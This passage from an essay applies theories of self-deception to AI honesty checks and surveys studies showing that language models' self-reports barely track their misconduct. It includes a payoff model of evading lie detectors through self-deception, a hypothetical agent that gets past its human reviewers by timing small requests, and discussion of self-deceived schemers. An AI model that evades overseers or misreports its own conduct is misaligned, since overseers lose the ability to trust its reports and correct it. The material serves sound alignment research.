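In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, von Hippel and Trivers (2011) add two advantages. Lying takes mental effort, which a self-deceiver avoids, and people may punish a falsehood less harshly if the speaker believed it. They also argue that people who think too well of themselves show more confidence than they should, which helps them socially. In *Deceit and Self-Deception*, a book chapter, Trivers suggests that mental effort gives liars away more than nervousness does. He adds that deceivers often suffer a sharp reversal of fortune when caught, which strengthens selection for deceiving well.

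### An experiment on persuasion and confidence

If Trivers is right, people should become more confident in themselves when they expect that they will need to persuade someone. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested this with 288 people, who took an intelligence test in anonymous groups of four. The experimenters told half of them, the contestants, that they could later earn €15 by convincing other participants face to face that they had done well. The other half did not yet know about these meetings. Everyone then privately estimated their chance of having scored in the top two of their group, under a payment rule that rewarded honest estimates.

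The contestants' average estimate was 62.0%, compared with 57.8% for the others. This difference was barely significant at the 5% level (p = 0.049), and was no longer significant without one participant in the comparison group who had estimated 5%. But the difference was larger in a second experiment with 400 people, at 60.8% against 54.4% (p = 0.006).

The researchers also tested whether confidence persuades. Each contestant saw a coloured ball that indicated, with 75% accuracy, whether they had been in the top two. The random errors made some contestants more confident than others who had done equally well, for reasons unrelated to their ability or personality. Each contestant then met four "employers", who could earn money by judging contestants accurately. Contestants could say only one sentence, giving the probability that they had been in the top two. Each extra percentage point of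 private confidence raised the employers' estimates by about 0.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.57). Most of this effect remained after the researchers controlled for the stated probability, so the contestants' manner probably conveyed some of their confidence.

These results support Trivers, because the private estimates were not made to impress anyone. In the second experiment, the researchers also looked for other motives, such as easing guilt about lying or appearing consistent, and found no evidence of them. However, half of all participants are in the top two of their group by definition, so accurate estimates would have averaged 50%. People who expected no meeting already overrated themselves by about 8 percentage points in the first experiment and 4 in the second. The prospect of persuading someone added about 4 and 6 points, respectively. Something else must explain the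 overconfidence of people who expected no meeting, unless they carry over the habit from daily life, where there is nearly always somebody to impress.

The experiment also provides little evidence on whether self-deceivers escape detection by people looking for lies. The researchers gave some employers a short lesson in spotting lies, expecting sincere confidence to matter more to them. But the random assignment of errors in the feedback went wrong in those sessions, and very few contestants saw a misleading ball. The limited results suggest that these employers recognised ability and ignored confidence.

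Pinker reserves the word "self-deception" for a system with two representations of the same fact, where the part with the accurate one controls what the other part learns. Overconfidence alone would not qualify, just as a thermostat that reads too high is inaccurate but not self-deceived. The experiment doesn't show that the contestants kept an accurate estimate elsewhere in their minds. Under Mele's conditions, they could still be self-deceived, because their motive may have biased how they remembered the test.

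### Self-deception as a by-product

In *The Spandrels of Self-Deception*, the philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen argues that selection did not favour self-deception. He imagines an early human who is asked whether there is food by the river. This person can keep the food by lying, but if he convinces himself that there is none, he won't go to get it and will end up worse off than if he had told the truth and shared it. To be favoured by selection, self-deception would therefore have to occur almost only when lying is useful, and Van Leeuwen says real-life self-deception is very unlike this.

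He also argues that people often deceive others without deceiving themselves, and themselves without deceiving others. The man by the river can lie without fooling himself. A nervous quarterback may persuade himthat his coach won't be angry if he plays badly, because the thought calms him, and may even hope that others believe the opposite and pity him. Self-deceivers also don't always convince other people. In a study by Tara MacDonald and Michael Ross, students predicted the future of their romantic relationships less accurately than their roommates and parents did. If many of those students were deceiving themselves, they weren't deceiving their roommates and parents.

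A trait that isn't useful can become common if it comes with traits that are. Biologists call such a trait a spandrel, after the roughly triangular spaces that form wherever arches stand side by side. Van Leeuwen argues that self-deception is a spandrel of the way human thinking works. His later paper, *Finite Rational Self-Deceivers*, links it to selective attention, the web of beliefs and cognitive dissonance (the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts). Each is useful. Nobody can attend to all the evidence, rebuilding one's whole view of the world after each surprise would be exhausting, and discomfort at a conflict may prompt a person to resolve it. Together they could also let someone ignore an unwelcome fact, even if doing so didn't help them fool other people.

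The example of the river counts more against some versions of Trivers's view than others. A person whose only belief about the food is false goes hungry. But on Trivers's picture the truth is still in his unconscious mind, and it might guide him as it guides Trivers's hand to the chalk. The drawback is what Trivers himself calls an inefficient, fragmented mental system. False beliefs about one's own character may also do less harm than false beliefs about food, since a man who overestimates his generosity can still find his way to the river.

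The other examples show that Trivers's explanation cannot cover every case, but it may still cover some. *Self-deception's adaptive value* (2012) defends von Hippel and Trivers against Van Leeuwen, arguing that self-deception produces a positive view of oneself, which increases biological fitness. Its subtitle mentions positive thinking and the winner effect, the tendency of animals that have won one contest to win the next.

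Pinker accepts Trivers's argument when self-deception helps to fool an audience, but thinks it fails when the supposed benefit is optimism. Suppose a venture has a 35% chance of success and is worth attempting. Selection could produce a person who attempts only ventures with a better than 50% chance, but deludes himself that this one has a 70% chance. It could also produce a person who knows the chance is 35% and attempts anything above 30%. Both would attempt the venture, but the deluded one will make mistakes whenever he uses his false estimate for something else. Similarly, someone who sets his thermometer 5° too high so that he dresses more lightly may leave his plants outside to freeze. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether self-deception is an adaptation or an evolutionary accident.

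### When self-deception pays

A simple model shows what Trivers's argument needs. Suppose an agent does not share its overseers' values. It can admit this and get 0, or it can claim to share them. The false claim earns *b* if the overseers believe it and costs *c* if they find out that it is false. They find out with probability *d* if the agent is lying, and with a lower probability *d′* if it has deceived itself. The self-deceiver also loses *e* by acting on a false view of itself. On average:

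- lying yields (1 − *d*)*b* − *dc* = *b* − *d*(*b* + *c*);
- self-deception yields *b* − *d′*(*b* + *c*) − *e*.

Self-deception therefore beats lying when

(*d* − *d′*)(*b* + *c*) > *e*.

The left-hand side is the reduction in the chance of exposure multiplied by everything exposure would take away. With the illustrative values *b* = 10, *c* = 40, *d* = 0.3 and *d′* = 0.1, lying yields −5, admission 0 and self-deception 5 − *e*. Self-deception is better than lying if *e* is below 10, but better than admission only if *e* is below 5. If *e* were 7, self-deception would be better than lying but worse than admission, so being better than lying is not enough for selection to favour it.

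Suppose now that *e* is 2 and the overseers get better at catching liars, but not at catching self-deceivers.

| Chance of catching a liar | Lying | Self-deception | Admission | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.5 | 3 | 0 | Lying |
| 10% | 5 | 3 | 0 | Lying |
| 14% | 3 | 3 | 0 | Lying and self-deception tie |
| 30% | −5 | 3 | 0 | Self-deception |
| 90% | −35 | 3 | 0 | Self-deception |

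A good lie detector makes lying a very bad strategy. But however good the detector is, self-deception still does better than candour unless the overseers catch more than 16% of self-deceivers, for example by comparing the agent's claims with its log.

They could also raise the penalty. If *c* were 90 instead of 40, self-deception would yield −2 and admission would be best. But if they are more lenient towards sincere mistakes, as von Hippel and Trivers suggest people are, the deterrent is weaker. If the penalty is 20 for a self-deceiver who is caught and 40 for a liar, self-deception yields 5 instead of 3.

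The argument so far assumes that self-deceivers are harder to catch than liars, but the reporting agent could be easier to catch if it deceives itself. An agent that knows it left out 12 failures can edit its log to hide them before anyone reads it. A self-excusing agent thinks it has nothing to hide, so it may hand over the log with its excuses attached. If the overseers read logs but cannot detect insincerity, *d′* could easily be higher than *d*, and lying would be the better strategy. Self-deception is an advantage when overseers look for signs of lying and rarely check the facts.

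An agent doesn't have to calculate any of this either. The payoffs matter only if agents that do better become more common. This can happen through genes, but also through a hiring process. Some AI safety researchers point to the heads of tobacco companies, many of whom sincerely believe that their work is justified. Someone who thought otherwise would probably never have got the job. The company promotes people who already hold the convenient belief, so no individual has to change his mind.

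### Honesty checks on AI systems

Harnad (2011), in *Deceiving ourselves about self-deception*, asked why unconscious robots would misinform themselves in order to misinform others more effectively. A robot has no sweating palms to control, so it could simply output the falsehood. This objection is fair if its audience sees only its output. But researchers can also examine a neural network's activations, and if these show that the network represents its own statement as false, they reveal the deception much as sweating palms can in a person.

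Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will select among AI systems much as it selects among organisms, because designs vary, developers copy features of successful ones, and some designs spread more than others. He then supposes that researchers have learned to read a system's beliefs reliably and make sure it reports them accurately, which is a very hard problem. Overseers could then expose many harmful plans just by asking.

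Hendrycks thinks this would be useful but insufficient, because a system could seem more benevolent than it was and believe the illusion itself. If it had to report whether it was working for the good of humans, and sincerely believed that a dangerous plan was safe, it could honestly report no danger, and its overseers would be unlikely to stop it. In the payoff model, a perfect honesty check raises *d* to 1 and leaves *d′* unchanged. Evans and colleagues feared a similar strategic delusion from penalising a system for contradicting its beliefs, but Hendrycks expects pressure from competition as well as training.

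*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) also suggests that something like this might well happen in AI systems, because people will probably examine them for lies more closely than they examine each other, especially if they learn to detect lies from a network's internal workings. This could favour systems that believe they are aligned when they are not. Carlsmith advises using lie detectors only for testing, not in training. If a detector's output affects the training score, training will favour any change that makes the detector react less. The model might stop making false claims, but it might also come to believe them, or represent them in a form that the detector misses.

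Testing can still act as a filter. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a developer trains many models that falsely claim to be open, of which 90% are lying and 10% are self-deceived. A detector rejects 90% of the liars and, by mistake, 10% of the self-deceived models. Of every 100 models, 9 liars and 9 self-deceivers get through. The test was well worth running because it removed 82 models with false claims, but half of those that remain are self-deceived, although nobody trained any of the models against the detector. A second round with the same detector might remove almost no more models if the remaining liars pass again for the same reasons.

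Sincere systems with bad goals seem easier to deal with than dishonest ones if they openly hold a view that their overseers reject, such as that some group's interests don't matter. The overseers could then learn of those goals and give the systems less power. Sincerity is less reassuring if the false belief is "this plan is safe" or "I report every serious failure", because the overseers would hear just what they hoped to hear.

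### Self-deceived schemers

Carlsmith uses the term "schemer" for an agent that acts aligned in order to gain power later. He points out that people can be wrong about motives of this kind, though we normally imagine that a schemer knows its own. A political candidate may think he is running for office to help people when he is really doing it for the status. He may half-know his motive or believe his own story completely.

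Carlsmith counts a self-deceived model as a schemer if, at some level, it performs well in training as part of a strategy for getting power for itself or other AI systems, and if it contains processes that will lead it to escape or seize control when the time is right. He does not count a model so self-deceived that it would no longer notice or use such an opportunity. If the model is still following the strategy, he does not think it matters much whether it is lying or mistaken about its motives, except that some lie detectors might catch only the lying model.

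The self-excusing agent is probably not a schemer by this standard. It leaves out failures because this makes its reports look clean, and nothing in the example suggests that it is waiting for anything. It would be a schemer if some process in it, unknown to the agent itself, kept looking for a chance to switch off the logging. Its "Yes" would be equally sincere in both cases, so its overseers could not use its sincerity to tell them apart.

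### Deception without deceptive thoughts

Some AI safety researchers argue that a system could deceive its overseers without having a deceptive thought or a flattering view of itself. In one imagined example, an AI system sends instructions to a biology laboratory. Its developers have trained it to shut down any thought that looks like the start of a deception. Human operators review the instructions and take longer over long ones. The system notices the delays, but its training blocks any thought about how to avoid review.

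The system does have many general ways to get past an obstacle. One is to translate a problem into an abstract network of points and connections, like those it uses for strategy games and routing data, and search for a path. Here, some points represent operators, and some connections represent how carefully each operator checks. The search finds a solution, which is to send a dozen small requests first and then the long one on a particular weekday. The system has found a way around its reviewers, and none of the steps looked deceptive. The developers can't easily train it to avoid such steps, because the same steps make it good at solving problems.

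The story's details are deliberately far-fetched, but the argument behind it is plausible. If deceiving its overseers would help a system reach its goals, a capable system may find a way to deceive them that its training did not block. If asked whether it tries to avoid review, it could sincerely say no. It would not be self-deceived on Mele's account, because no wish to think well of itself has biased its judgement. It is closer to the uninformed agent, except that its training has removed the thoughts it would need to answer correctly. Training a model never to think about deception may therefore also prevent it from noticing when it deceives.

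### Training is not evolution

Natural selection works on a population whose members differ partly by chance. Most language models learn by gradient descent, in which the training procedure repeatedly calculates how to improve the model's score by slightly changing its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. There is no competition for food, and *b* and *c* matter only if the scoring includes them. If a customer discovers an omission a year after a model's release, the developer may lose the customer, but this doesn't change the model's parameters.

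This is a good reason not to apply Trivers's argument directly to training. If raters reward a model for describing itself as open and nobody penalises it for insincerity, then *d* and *d′* are the same during training and self-deception has no advantage. The argument becomes relevant once developers include a lie detector in the scoring. Gradient descent might then find self-deception faster than evolution would, because it doesn't rely on random mutations. But it might instead find an easier way to evade the detector without changing the model's beliefs.

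It is also unclear how much the outcome of training depends on the route taken to it. Evolution has to build organisms in small steps, which may be why it has so rarely produced wheels. Carlsmith cites work by Chris Mingard and colleagues suggesting that, in some settings, gradient descent produces roughly the models one would get by drawing random parameters until some happened to perform well. If so, a model can become self-deceived without passing through useful intermediate stages, and the likelihood of this depends on how common self-deceived models are among those that get high scores. Carlsmith guesses that the route does make a difference.

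The objection has less force against Hendrycks, who is mainly concerned with selection between systems. Developers keep some models and abandon others, and customers choose between them. This is selection in a fairly literal sense, although it has had far fewer generations than natural selection, and people can change its criteria at any time.

### The cost of a false self-image

Pinker's point about the thermometer suggests that *e* could be high. An agent that wrongly believes it reports every serious failure will not ask for a second check or warn a customer, and it will predict its own conduct badly when it makes plans. The more an agent relies on its view of itself, the more such errors it will make. Selecting for competent work would then also select for accurate self-knowledge.

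But this depends on whether the agent uses its view of itself for anything besides answering questions. Pinker notes that if only one decision rule uses a representation, a separate representation isn't needed. A language model might answer "I value openness" by habit, as people say "fine, thanks", with no view of itself behind the words and no effect on its work. Then *e* would be about zero, but it would be hard to call the model self-deceived. The model could also have an accurate record of its conduct that guides its actions and a flattering one that guides its answers. *e* would be small here too, and this case is much closer to what Trivers describes, but something has to keep the two records separate.

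### Poor self-knowledge without selection

A model may develop a false self-image without any of these mechanisms. Training usually scores a model on whether its answers are correct or people like them. When a model describes its own values, the people scoring the description rarely know whether it is true, so they can reward it only for sounding right. A model trained like this could easily end up describing itself in a way that has little to do with its conduct. The description would probably be flattering, because the developer's examples describe a model that behaves well. As in Van Leeuwen's explanation, the false self-image serves no purpose. It comes from training the model's conduct and its self-description separately.

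This seems the better explanation for present systems, mostly because it requires neither a lie detector in training nor a motive in the model. It also suggests an easier remedy, since developers could train models on checkable questions about the models' own conduct. If selection is at work, that remedy may not last, because any later pressure to look good while passing lie checks would push a model's self-image back towards flattery, at least wherever nobody was checking the facts. How well current models know themselves has to be measured, but measuring an error doesn't reveal which of these processes produced it.

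### What evidence would decide

For people, the most useful missing evidence is a direct comparison of *d* and *d′*. Two groups would tell the same falsehood about themselves, one knowingly and the other after talking themselves into it, to listeners with money at stake. Trivers suggested something similar in 2000, when he proposed adding measures of self-deception to existing research on lie detectors. If listeners caught both groups equally often, the original argument would be much weaker, although leniency towards sincere speakers could still favour self-deception. Van Leeuwen suggests a broader test of whether the situations in which people deceive themselves closely match those in which lying would be useful to them, as they should if Trivers is right.

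AI systems allow a more controlled experiment, because researchers can train many copies of the same model. They could reward every copy for reports that please its overseers, and split the copies into three groups. They would penalise the first group whenever a lie detector judged a report insincere, leave the second unchecked, and penalise the third whenever a report contradicted the log. If lie detection selects for self-deception, the first group should end up believing more flattering falsehoods about itself than the second. If poor self-knowledge comes only from a lack of training, the first two groups should be about equally wrong, and the third should become more accurate.

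It would be hard to show that the first group believed its reports and had not just learned to evade the detector. One test would be to let each agent pay for an independent review before a customer sees its work, with a large penalty for any failure that reaches the customer. An agent that knows it has left failures out of its report has a reason to buy the review, while one that believes its own clean report would skip it and lose more money when the customer found the failures.

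## What language models' reports about their own values track

A language model asked whether it would use a forbidden tool to get a job done will probably say no. This answer is evidence about that model only if models that do use forbidden tools tend to answer differently. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) describes a test in which all the models gave the same answer, whether or not they went on to use the forbidden tool. The test gives a model jobs that a permitted tool and a forbidden one can do equally well, and puts it under growing pressure to use the forbidden one. All twelve entries in the study (nine models, three of which appear both with and without reasoning) predicted that they would never use the forbidden tool. Three never did, and the other nine used it about 42% of the time on average.

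### Self-knowledge as prediction

Blandfort and Pawar treat self-knowledge as the ability to predict one's own conduct. They used nine behavioural evaluations, most of which measure misconduct, such as lying under pressure, breaking an airline's rules for an insistent customer, or blackmailing someone in a staged office scenario. Others measure demographic bias, accuracy on exam questions, and how often a model hands a customer over to a human.

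Each evaluation measures how often a model misbehaves under several conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, the model answers an exam question correctly, the user insists that another option is right, and the rate is how often the model gives in. The conditions are academic subjects, since a model may give in more often on law than on chemistry. For each subject, the researchers asked the model how many times out of 100 it would change its answer. They then calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. A model that makes the same prediction for every subject scores 0, because its predictions don't show where it is more likely to give in.

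On average, the models' direct self-reports had a correlation of only 0.04 with how often they gave in. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would give in 0% of the time in every subject. The researchers could better predict the subjects in which it gave in most often (a correlation of 0.37) by averaging how often the other models gave in.

The models' predictions about their own conduct were wrong but largely consistent from one trial to the next. Researchers also used a list experiment to let six of the models answer without revealing their response to any one item. Each model reported only how many items on a list it would do, and the researchers estimated the answer on the sensitive item by comparing lists with and without it. These estimates had a correlation of about zero with the models' conduct.

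The correlation rose when models had more information. It was 0.19 when a model could see its own measured rates in other conditions, and 0.24 when it could see the exact test questions and predicted what it would do on each. The higher figure is less than a third of what a perfect predictor could have achieved given the noise in the measurements.

### Whose conduct the answers describe

Even a correlation of 0.24 could arise without self-knowledge. A model given a confusing law question may predict that it will give in only because it predicts the same of any assistant. The researchers therefore asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". They also checked how well the average of the other models' answers about themselves predicted the model's behaviour.

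| What the question contains | The model's answer about itself | Its answer about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The column for a model's answers about itself has the lowest numbers, though it should have the highest if the model had special knowledge of itself. With the exact test questions, the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be chance, so the safest conclusion is that asking about the model itself doesn't improve the predictions. The comparison with 0.35 is slightly unfair, because an average of many answers is less noisy than one answer. But Blandfort and Pawar also compared single models. A model's predictions from the test questions had a correlation of 0.27 with its own conduct and 0.25 with other models' conduct,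 an advantage of only 0.02.

They ran a similar check on the measured rates. Claude Sonnet 4, which was not among the models they tested, predicted each model's conduct from its record better than the model itself did from the same record (0.28 against 0.19). Claude Sonnet 4 might just be better at reading records, so the researchers also had six models read each other's. The models predicted conduct about as well from their own records (0.24) as from other models' (0.25), so the useful information was in the record, and a model had no advantage in using its own.

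The best predictor was the average conduct of the other models, at 0.53. Once the researchers controlled for that average, direct self-report added nothing they could detect. Predictions from the test questions added a little (a partial correlation of 0.12), but a model could achieve this by reading the questions well.

The models behaved nearly alike in exam accuracy, where only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a model, so each had little distinctive behaviour to report. But about 97% of the reliable variation in breaking the airline's rules was model-specific, and self-report did no better there. That evaluation had only seven conditions in the final test. A model could also see only the start of a long conversation, so self-report may have failed because such conversations are hard to forecast.

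The self-reports of larger and newer models were not clearly more accurate. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, they scored 0.02 higher than those of smaller models (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.17), which does not rule out a modest improvement.

### The flattering shift

Asking models about themselves did affect their answers in another way. On the six evaluations where a high rate is bad, they predicted lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 15 percentage points when working from a description and 9 points when given the exact test questions. They predicted slightly higher rates for themselves on exam accuracy, where a high rate is good. The shift nearly disappeared on demographic bias, where the researchers' measure has no flattering direction. So the models were not simply giving lower numbers whenever a question was about them.

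Asking a model about AI agents in general, instead of about itself, removes much of the bias from its predictions but doesn't make the individual answers more accurate. Across all nine evaluations, direct self-reports were 19 points too low on average, compared with 7 for the general question, but the average size of the errors, ignoring direction, was about the same (25 and 27 points). The more flattering answer was sometimes more accurate. On an evaluation of reward hacking, where a model can score higher by choosing an answer it believes is wrong, predictions about AI agents in general were 31 points too high, while predictions about the model itself were only 2 points too low. On the forbidden tools, predictions were too low by 35 points for AI agents in general and 42 for the model itself.

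Part of the shift comes from how models interpret the question. In a follow-up experiment, 72% of answers about the model itself were exactly 0. This fell to 49% when the researchers changed only the subject of the question to a typical AI agent. The replies suggest that a model treats "would you" as a request for its policy and answers "I would not", but treats the same question about a typical AI agent as a request for an estimate. Similarly, a cashier who says she would steal from the till zero times in 100 is probably declaring her honesty rather than making a forecast.

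Describing the misconduct in more detail could make the answers worse. When the researchers explained that they would count how often a model chose a wrong answer to earn points, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction fell from 75% to 0%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell from 44% to 8%. An overseer who describes in detail the misconduct she is worried about may therefore get a firmer denial and learn less.

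Blandfort and Pawar wrote down their main predictions before the final test, and most held. They analysed the flattering shift only afterwards, so that result is more tentative. They could not tell whether models recognised the evaluations and behaved better as a result. They also used only light reasoning settings. A single percentage may lose information if a model's honest answer is "it depends".

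Because the score is based on correlations, the researchers left a model out of the score for an evaluation if it never misbehaved in any condition, since there was nothing to rank. "I would not" was a true answer for several of the newest models on some evaluations, but these cases do not raise their scores. Leaving them out would matter if the score were meant to measure how often models tell the truth about themselves. But a denial is no more informative for being true, because models that did misbehave denied it too.

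### Models that training made harmful

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, reached a more encouraging result. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow fault makes it harmful in many other ways. To produce it, Vaugrante and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure code. They then tried to reverse it by training the same models on correct answers or secure code.

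To measure harmfulness, the researchers gave each version 320 provocative prompts, such as requests for advice on running a scam, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies. They also asked each version whether it was harmless or harmful, without showing it any examples of its conduct. Depending on the format, it had to choose between the two words, rate itself on a scale, give a number, or answer an unrelated question in one of two languages, one standing for "harmless" and the other for "harmful".

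| Version | Measured harmfulness (0 to 1) | Self-assessed harmfulness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| After wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After wrong, then correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After insecure, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The original models scored about 0.07 for harmfulness. Across all 15 versions, measured and self-assessed harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79, so the more harmful versions generally rated themselves as more harmful.

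The corrected trivia models' harmfulness score of 0.43 and self-assessment of 0.14 are on different scales, so the gap doesn't show that the models thought themselves three times better than they were. The self-assessment is an average over the four formats, while the harmfulness score counts only the worst of ten replies to each prompt. Suppose each of a model's replies has an independent 5.5% chance of being as harmful as possible and is otherwise completely harmless. The model would then give at least one harmful reply in ten tries on 1 − 0.945¹⁰ ≈ 43% of prompts, and score 0.43. If it rated itself at 0.14, one could just as well say that it overestimated its harmfulness.

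Comparing the changes in each measure is safer, and it gives some reason for concern. After corrective training on trivia, the largest model's harmfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.18, while the two smaller models' average must have fallen only from about 0.67 to about 0.55. The smaller models' self-assessments also fell, and they cannot have averaged more than 0.21, because the average across all three models was 0.14. Corrective training seems to have improved the smaller models' self-descriptions much more than their conduct, although the worst-of-ten score also makes improvements in conduct look smaller than they are.

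The high self-ratings after training on wrong trivia have another possible explanation. Those models had learned to give false answers, so a model that still represents itself as harmless might call itself harmful because that is the false answer. This can't explain everything, because the models trained on insecure code also rated themselves as more harmful, and nobody had trained them to answer questions falsely. But their self-ratings rose much less. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may just teach a model to describe itself as misaligned, without any self-examination. They also warn that a model capable of strategic deception could misreport what it knows.

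An earlier experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, *Tell me about yourself* (2025), found that models could be aware of more specific habits. As Vaugrante and colleagues describe it, the experimenters fine-tuned models to write insecure code or make risky decisions. The training examples demonstrated these habits without describing them, but the models could later say what they had learned to do, without examples in the prompt. Overseers would want the reporting agent to have this ability, because if training had taught it to leave failures out of its reports, it could tell them so even without a log.

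### Stated and revealed preferences

Researchers have also compared models' stated preferences with their revealed preferences, which are inferred from their choices. The two agree most when the choice a model faces closely resembles the question it was asked.

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, showed five unnamed frontier models pairs drawn from 72 possible donation recipients and asked which they preferred. In separate conversations, they asked the models which recipient a user should give money to. The two rankings were almost identical, with correlations from 0.94 to 0.98. The connection is real, because the researchers didn't tell the models to follow their own preferences. But the two questions are very similar, and the second prompt said the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own tastes.

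The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they liked less. When three of the models refused to advise about the recipients they liked best, they almost always said the choice was personal to the user. They gave that reason in only 51% to 61% of refusals about the recipients they liked least, and often said instead that they had to stay neutral. A user who received one such refusal could not tell that the reason depended partly on the model's preferences.

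The connection weakened when the models had to perform tasks. The researchers told them that correct answers to reading questions would win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they liked the recipient, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear effect. On longer agentic tasks, preferences had no detectable effect on performance. In the value-leakage experiments, however, Betley and colleagues found that models' persistence at a task depended on who would receive the resulting donation. The results may differ because a model finds it easier to give up early than to vary the accuracy of its answers, but the two studies also used different tasks.

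*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found a similar gap in seven models. The models' choices between pairs of outcomes were so consistent that a single ranking for each model and topic predicted 94% of further choices correctly. But when the researchers offered these outcomes as incentives, the models did not work for them as the rankings implied. A model can therefore have consistent preferences that have little influence on its work. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to predict their behaviour in the last round of economic games, when they had no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money a model would get for itself.

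The measured gap between a model's stated values and its choices can depend on how researchers ask. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, had 24 models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by choosing between pairs of them. They then inferred a second ranking from the models' choices in concrete dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, its two rankings had a correlation of about 0.2. When it could also answer "it depends" or "equal" to the questions about pairs of values, the correlation rose to about 0.7, because the researchers excluded those answers. When models could decline to choose in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, since few decisive choices were left.

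The same model can appear to mostly follow its stated values or hardly follow them at all, depending on the format. Many models probably have no settled order among these values, and forcing them to answer makes it look as if they do. Mahajan and colleagues also reminded each model of its stated ranking before giving it the dilemmas. The reminder did not reliably bring models' choices closer to their stated rankings, and it made the Claude models' choices less consistent with them.

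Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, turned items from personality questionnaires into statements about the kind of advice a model gives, and then into dilemmas in which a user needs advice. In one, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and has not checked their savings or work schedule. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, but in dilemmas that divided human judges, most of the models recommended the impulsive option more than half the time.

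A rating of 3 out of 7 cannot be converted into a percentage of dilemmas, so this mismatch has the same weakness as the comparison of 0.43 with 0.14. The models' self-ratings also often failed to predict which models would give more impulsive advice. This is stronger evidence because the comparison requires only that both scales put the models in the right order.

### Large changes and ordinary tendencies

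The correlations of 0.79 and 0.04 measure different things. Vaugrante and colleagues compared versions of a model that training had made more or less harmful overall. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether a single version could predict in which situations it was more likely to misbehave. In a made-up example, a model misbehaves in 2%, 4% and 6% of cases in three situations, and fine-tuning raises these rates to 50%, 70% and 90%. The original model predicts 4% for every situation and the fine-tuned version predicts 70%. These predictions correctly show which version is worse, so they would do well in Vaugrante and colleagues' test, but both versions would score 0 in Blandfort and Pawar's because neither varies its prediction between situations.

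The size and source of the tendency probably matter too. Fine-tuning on hundreds of similar examples gives a model a strong tendency and may also change how it describes itself. An ordinary tendency, such as giving in more often on law than on chemistry, is a by-product of all the model's training, none of which rewards the model for knowing about it. As a further reason, Blandfort and Pawar suggest that when a model answers a prompt, its activations may well contain information about the answer it is about to give, but need not contain a record of how often it does something across many prompts.

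Their attempts to train self-knowledge fit this suggestion. After learning to predict features of its own next reply, Llama 3.3 70B predicted them correctly 73.6% of the time on new kinds of question, up from 45.8%. But the correlation between its direct self-reports and its general conduct rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. When they instead trained models on records of how often the models answered "yes" to certain kinds of question, the models got better at predicting those rates. But the training also changed how the models answered, so their predictions may partly describe how they behaved before it.

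The best reading of these findings is that models can sometimes report a large change from training, but usually cannot report their ordinary tendencies. This is a conjecture, because nobody seems to have tested both kinds of tendency with the same controls. The missing experiment, which would be easy to run, is to ask the models trained on wrong trivia how harmful AI systems in general are. If they rated other systems as harmful too, training might just have given them a more negative view of AI, but the case for self-knowledge would be much stronger if they rated only themselves as harmful.

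It is hard to say whether the reporting agent can describe its own habit of omitting failures. If its developer trained it intensively on a task that rewarded clean-looking reports, the habit could be a large, consistent change that the agent is able to describe. If that reward was a small part of a long and varied training, the habit might be as hard to describe as any other.

### Why a flattering bias is not yet self-deception

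A model that predicts better conduct for itself than for other AI agents may not be deceiving itself. On Mele's account, self-deception requires a motive, and a developer's flattering training examples could produce the same answers without one. The bias would then have begun as a habit of speech, and the model need not have misread any evidence about its conduct. For most of Blandfort and Pawar's questions, it had no such evidence, so it was in the position of the uninformed agent.

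Two of their other results also count against a motive to protect the model's own image. When they asked six models about the forbidden tools again, naming each of the six in turn, every model gave the same flat denial for all six. A wish to protect its own image would not obviously lead a model to defend a competitor's product, but a trained habit of saying that AI models behave well would. The models also made equally accurate predictions from their own records and from other models' records, so there was no sign that they read their own less carefully.

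However, the shift is towards what sounds good, and naming the misconduct more plainly made some models deny it more. A motive would explain both findings, and the experiments on motivated reasoning show that models' preferences can bias their conclusions in other tasks. But a habit of denying whatever sounds bad would explain both findings equally well. The models could also be lying. Blandfort and Pawar tried changing the models' incentives to answer honestly, but say that this cannot fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting. A model that says "I would not" to state its policy may also have no false belief about its conduct.

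A better test for a motive is whether a model excuses failures in its own record that it would count against another model. Blandfort and Pawar's comparison of records is close to this test, but it measures only whether a model ranks the conditions correctly. If a model subtracted 20 points from each of its own failure rates but not from other models', its rankings would be just as good, and the comparison would miss the bias.

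## Whether a sincere but self-serving report is dishonest

Suppose an agent really has deceived itself. It wanted a good verdict on its openness, found an excuse for each of its 12 omissions, and then told its overseers that it shares their commitment. It isn't lying, because it believes what it said, and Evans and colleagues would call it honest for the same reason. But "honest" seems too generous a word for an agent that reached its belief in this way. Someone who thinks so might argue as follows:

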